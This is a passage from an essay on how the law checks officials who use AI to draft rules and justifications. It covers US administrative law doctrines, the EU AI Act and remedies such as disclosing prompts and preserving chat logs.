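Kingsland is subject mainly to Georgia law. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers US federal agencies and gives outsiders several chances to challenge the reasons for a rule.

The earliest check is notice and comment, the consultation on proposed rules that Broughel took as his main example. Commenters can point out that a rule won't serve its stated purpose, and the agency must respond to significant comments before the rule takes effect. Writing that response used to take work, so the response was some evidence that a person had thought about the objection. Aida's *Ticking the Boxes* argues that the law treats writing as a proxy for intellectual engagement, and that language models have made writing take little effort. DOGE's plan allowed 0.01 seconds of human review per comment, according to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum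 Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. At that rate, one person would review 20,000 comments in 200 seconds.

Commenters can cheat as well. Skerry cites a Southern California air-quality authority that received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a plan to phase out gas appliances, then rejected it.

A federal appeals court has held that an agency may breach its duty to consider public comments if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of them. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that relied on a skewed AI summary would run the same risk. But a challenger would first have to discover that the summary was skewed.

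#### Reasons that fit the evidence

Courts can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A safety agency had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, then repealed the requirement because most manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under the test from that case, a rule is arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to attribute to expertise.

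A rule written with careless use of AI can easily fail this test, for instance if the model invents a study or loses track of a long record. Better models will make fewer such errors, and a capable one could find each objection in the record and answer it. The polished justifications that Broughel worried about could therefore satisfy *State Farm*, because courts applying the test compare the reasons with the evidence and do not consider whether the decision was made before the reasons were written.

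Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when told to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. However, he expects models to supply weak but defensible arguments on request, and these are usually enough to justify a self-serving policy.

*State Farm* helps more against a slanted simulator. Courts require an agency that relies on a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend any that critics challenge. A federal official who built an elasticity of 3 into his tax simulator would have to disclose it, and opponents could produce better estimates. He might still win in court, since judges tend to defer to agencies on technical questions.

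#### Reasons that the official made up

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to believe an official's stated goal. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said the 2020 census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could support asking the question, but found that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back to the Commerce Department. The administration then dropped the question.

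An official with a plausible rationale can still fail this test, as Ross did. He lost because the records counted against him, and the court saw some of them only because a judge let the challengers look beyond the file the department had compiled. Courts allow that only after a strong showing of bad faith.

AI could make such evidence scarcer or better. An official who gets his arguments from a chatbot needs to consult fewer colleagues, so he leaves fewer emails, but his prompts can also serve as evidence if somebody keeps them. If Ross had asked a chatbot for a voting-rights argument to justify a question he had already decided to ask, that prompt would have been striking evidence. It would not have settled the case by itself, because the Court also said that officials may arrive with policy preferences, ask lawyers to find support for them, and have unstated reasons alongside a genuine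 stated one.

Agencies have to pass these tests, but legislatures do not. Congress need not give reasons for a tax schedule, and courts usually uphold an economic law if they can think of a legitimate purpose it might serve. A government that controls the legislature can therefore avoid the whole procedure by passing an AI-designed rule as a statute.

### When nobody knows that AI helped

To challenge an agency's use of AI, people have to know which rules AI helped write. The law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not disclose this, and that readers often cannot tell AI-written text from human writing (the abstract of her paper appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Whether people find out can depend on luck. Wilkins mentions a member of Congress who was found to have used Claude on a defence bill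 because the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record.

The presumption of regularity makes the gap harder to close. Under it, courts ordinarily assume that the government follows the rules and tells the truth about how it reached a decision (Kranz 2025, *When Government Gets It Right*). A challenger needs evidence to overcome this presumption. The best evidence may be the agency's AI prompts, but a court will seldom order their release until the challenger has shown that something is wrong. Dooling argues that the presumption was tolerable while people could assume that agencies controlled the writing of their own rules. The use of contractors weakened that assumption, and in her view AI destroys it. Courts have begun to question the presumption in recent years, according to Kranz, but for reasons broader than AI.

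Public records requests can also reveal how agencies use AI to write rules, but the process is slow. Student Defense (2026), an advocacy group, sued the Education Department in June over requests it had filed in February about the department's use of AI in rulemaking. The law allows 20 business days for a reply. Another group sued in October 2025 for records about SweetREX, and Skerry found the case still unresolved in May 2026.

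A dispute over grants suggests what challengers might find. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities related to diversity, equity and inclusion. A lawsuit revealed the prompts, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that ending the grants was unconstitutional and beyond DOGE's authority. She noted that staff had examined none of the applications and had used ChatGPT to help produce rationales, CBS News reported.

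The grant holders had advantages that people affected by a regulation may lack. Each knew they had lost money. According to the opinion of the Southern District of New York (2026), the plaintiffs also alleged that at least 1,400 other recipients got almost identical letters within three days. Those letters suggested that nobody had weighed the grants one by one, whereas a single well-written regulation gives outsiders no such clue.

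In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that officials with a duty to give reasons breach it when they leave the writing to someone else, because people discover the flaws in an argument by trying to write it down. She would forbid most of this ghostwriting whether or not anybody detects it. She applies the argument to lobbyists and contractors as well as machines, and even to officials who edit a draft that came from outside. Her argument is persuasive about carelessness, but it does less to expose a hidden aim, since an official can write a false justification without help. For exposing a hidden aim, what officials asked the AI to do matters more than who wrote the sentences.

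### What agencies and supporters reply

Agencies answer that people remain in charge. The Environmental Protection Agency says its staff will supervise the AI that sorts its comments, and a former general counsel of DOGE wrote that agencies still need lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after the AI finishes. Ascher and Lewis cite both statements and concede that pure rubber-stamping may be unrealistic.

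Supporters add that the old methods were poor. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Executive that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by topic. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government* reports that he prefers "leashes" to guardrails, because a person holding a leash can supervise an AI without fixing its path in advance. Nay and Paredes (2025), in *How AI can help regulators get out of entrepreneurs' way*, hope that AI will help regulators see whether a proposed rule is likely to do more good than harm.

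Dooling thinks that promising a "human in the loop" is not enough. In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, she notes that DOGE promised one too, and its slides gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed or final rule. Ascher would treat a model like a capable junior employee, let it produce only as much text as staff have time to check, and keep it away from tasks where checking takes as long as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can verify that a rule fits one court decision, but can hardly verify that it fits every decision.

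Human review of this kind would probably have caught Kingsland's nonexistent zoning district. It offers less protection when the policy-maker's aims are misaligned, because a diligent reviewer working for that policy-maker may check every citation and still approve the rule.

### What EU law requires

The European Union regulates the use of AI more directly. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025, it has banned a few practices, including social scoring. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits or helping judges interpret the law. A public body that uses such a system has to assess its effects on fundamental rights beforehand, assign people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months.

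The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses described here.

Even after that date, the duties will not apply to most of the uses in the table above, because the list of high-risk uses does not include drafting laws or designing policy. The list covers an AI that decides whether one widow receives a housing benefit, but not an AI that designs a rule excluding all widows from it, even though the rule affects far more people.

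A separate duty in the EU AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, comes closer to covering officials who use AI to write rules. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. An exception applies if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act does not say how long the review must take, so an official who skimmed an AI's draft and published it under his own name could claim the exception.

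Older European law covers some of what the AI Act leaves out. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions about individuals, but not the making of general rules. The EU's treaties require EU legal acts to state reasons. They also let the EU's courts annul an act for "misuse of powers", meaning that an institution adopted it mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. As in the census case, challengers have difficulty finding objective evidence of the real purpose. National authorities mostly answer to their own countries' courts, some of which apply a similar doctrine.

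### Remedies and the failures they would catch

Neither the AI Act nor American law clearly requires a government to publish the objective it gave to an AI. Reformers have proposed such a requirement and several other remedies, each suited to a different failure.

| Remedy | Failure it would catch | How an official might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing prompts and objectives | The written objective differs from the stated goal | Write a tidy prompt for publication |
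| Preserving logs | The official tidied the prompts or repeated the search until the result suited him | Use a private account, or give instructions in person |
| Publishing the simulator | Slanted assumptions favour one policy | Pick an assumption that some expert has defended |
| Independent reruns | The official or the AI designer left out better policies | Choose the most convenient of several near-best policies |
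| Expiry dates | The policy does harm that nobody predicted or could prove | Renew it with a fresh rationale |
| Naming a responsible official | Everybody blames the AI | Name a subordinate |

Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* contains the most detailed proposal for disclosure. His organisation, Governing for Impact, asked the federal personnel office whether it had used AI on a proposed rule about civil servants and, if so, which product it chose, what prompts staff entered, what output they got, and how they used and checked it. Ascher argues that agencies already have to reveal the critical facts and assumptions behind a rule, though he admits that this duty may not cover every use of AI. Congress requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses, but a challenger cannot tell from an inventory which rules a tool helped to write.

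Voluntary disclosure of AI use would probably fail. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that a judge who already doubts an agency's reasons may rule against it on learning that AI helped develop them. Agencies that admit using AI would then bear a risk that silent ones avoid. Requiring agencies to state for every rule whether and how AI contributed would remove the advantage of staying silent, and a false statement would be evidence of bad faith.

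Auditors need complete logs to check what officials disclose. An official could work out a self-serving policy in one session, then open another and ask a neutral question that leads to the same answer. Auditors would notice if they had both sessions. Kingsland's logs came from a free personal-style account and survived because Spell had kept them. Official advice can lead staff to delete such logs. The Georgia Technology Authority's *GS-25-001 Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI* tell staff to label AI-generated content, but also to protect data by regularly clearing their chats. Slides from the State of Georgia on keeping AI logs list "transitory by default" among current trends.

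Governments have good reasons not to publish every chat log. Chats may contain citizens' private details, and staff may stop asking a model for the best objections to their own plans if they expect their questions to appear in a newspaper. Most of the material is also routine. When cities in Washington state released their logs, reporters found employees debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A government could keep every log and release only those that relate to a rule. If it also published a cryptographic commitment to each log when the session ended, as Canetti and colleagues' seller does with her hidden price, nobody could alter the log later without detection.

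Publishing simulators and rerunning the search would do the most to address the failures described in earlier sections, but few governments yet use AI to run such searches. ChatGPT, for example, did not search for the data-centre ordinance that scored best on a formula. Where an official asked a language model instead, auditors can repeat the question. Ascher advises agencies to do this themselves with slightly different wording, because varying answers reveal uncertainty. An auditor could also remove the official's opinions from the prompt and check whether the model still recommends the same policy.

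An expiry date can help hold officials to account without anyone having to uncover their motives. If a tax is due to lapse after three years, its defenders have to show what it has done, and by then there is real data to check the simulator's forecasts against. This would catch honest errors as well as hidden aims. However, an AI can write a case for renewal as easily as it wrote the original one, so the law should require a comparison with forecasts that officials recorded at the start. Expiry dates also favour whoever benefits when a rule disappears, since a government that wants to repeal safety regulations could simply let them lapse.

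Naming a minister as the official responsible for a rule would make it harder for her to claim that the computer chose the policy. She would have to sign the rule, state what she asked the AI to do, and explain the choice to a legislative committee without the AI's help. Nobody could honestly give that explanation after the 12 minutes of review that DOGE proposed for each deregulatory decision. Like Hurwicz's other safeguards, this one works only if voters, courts or a legislature are willing to act.

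These checks take staff time, and agencies turned to AI partly because they were short of it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns that past efforts to control agencies piled up procedures until government became less effective and harder to understand. That is a reason to reserve reruns and full disclosure for rules with large effects. Keeping logs takes little enough work to require for every rule, and it has to start before anyone suspects a problem because nobody can recreate the logs afterwards.
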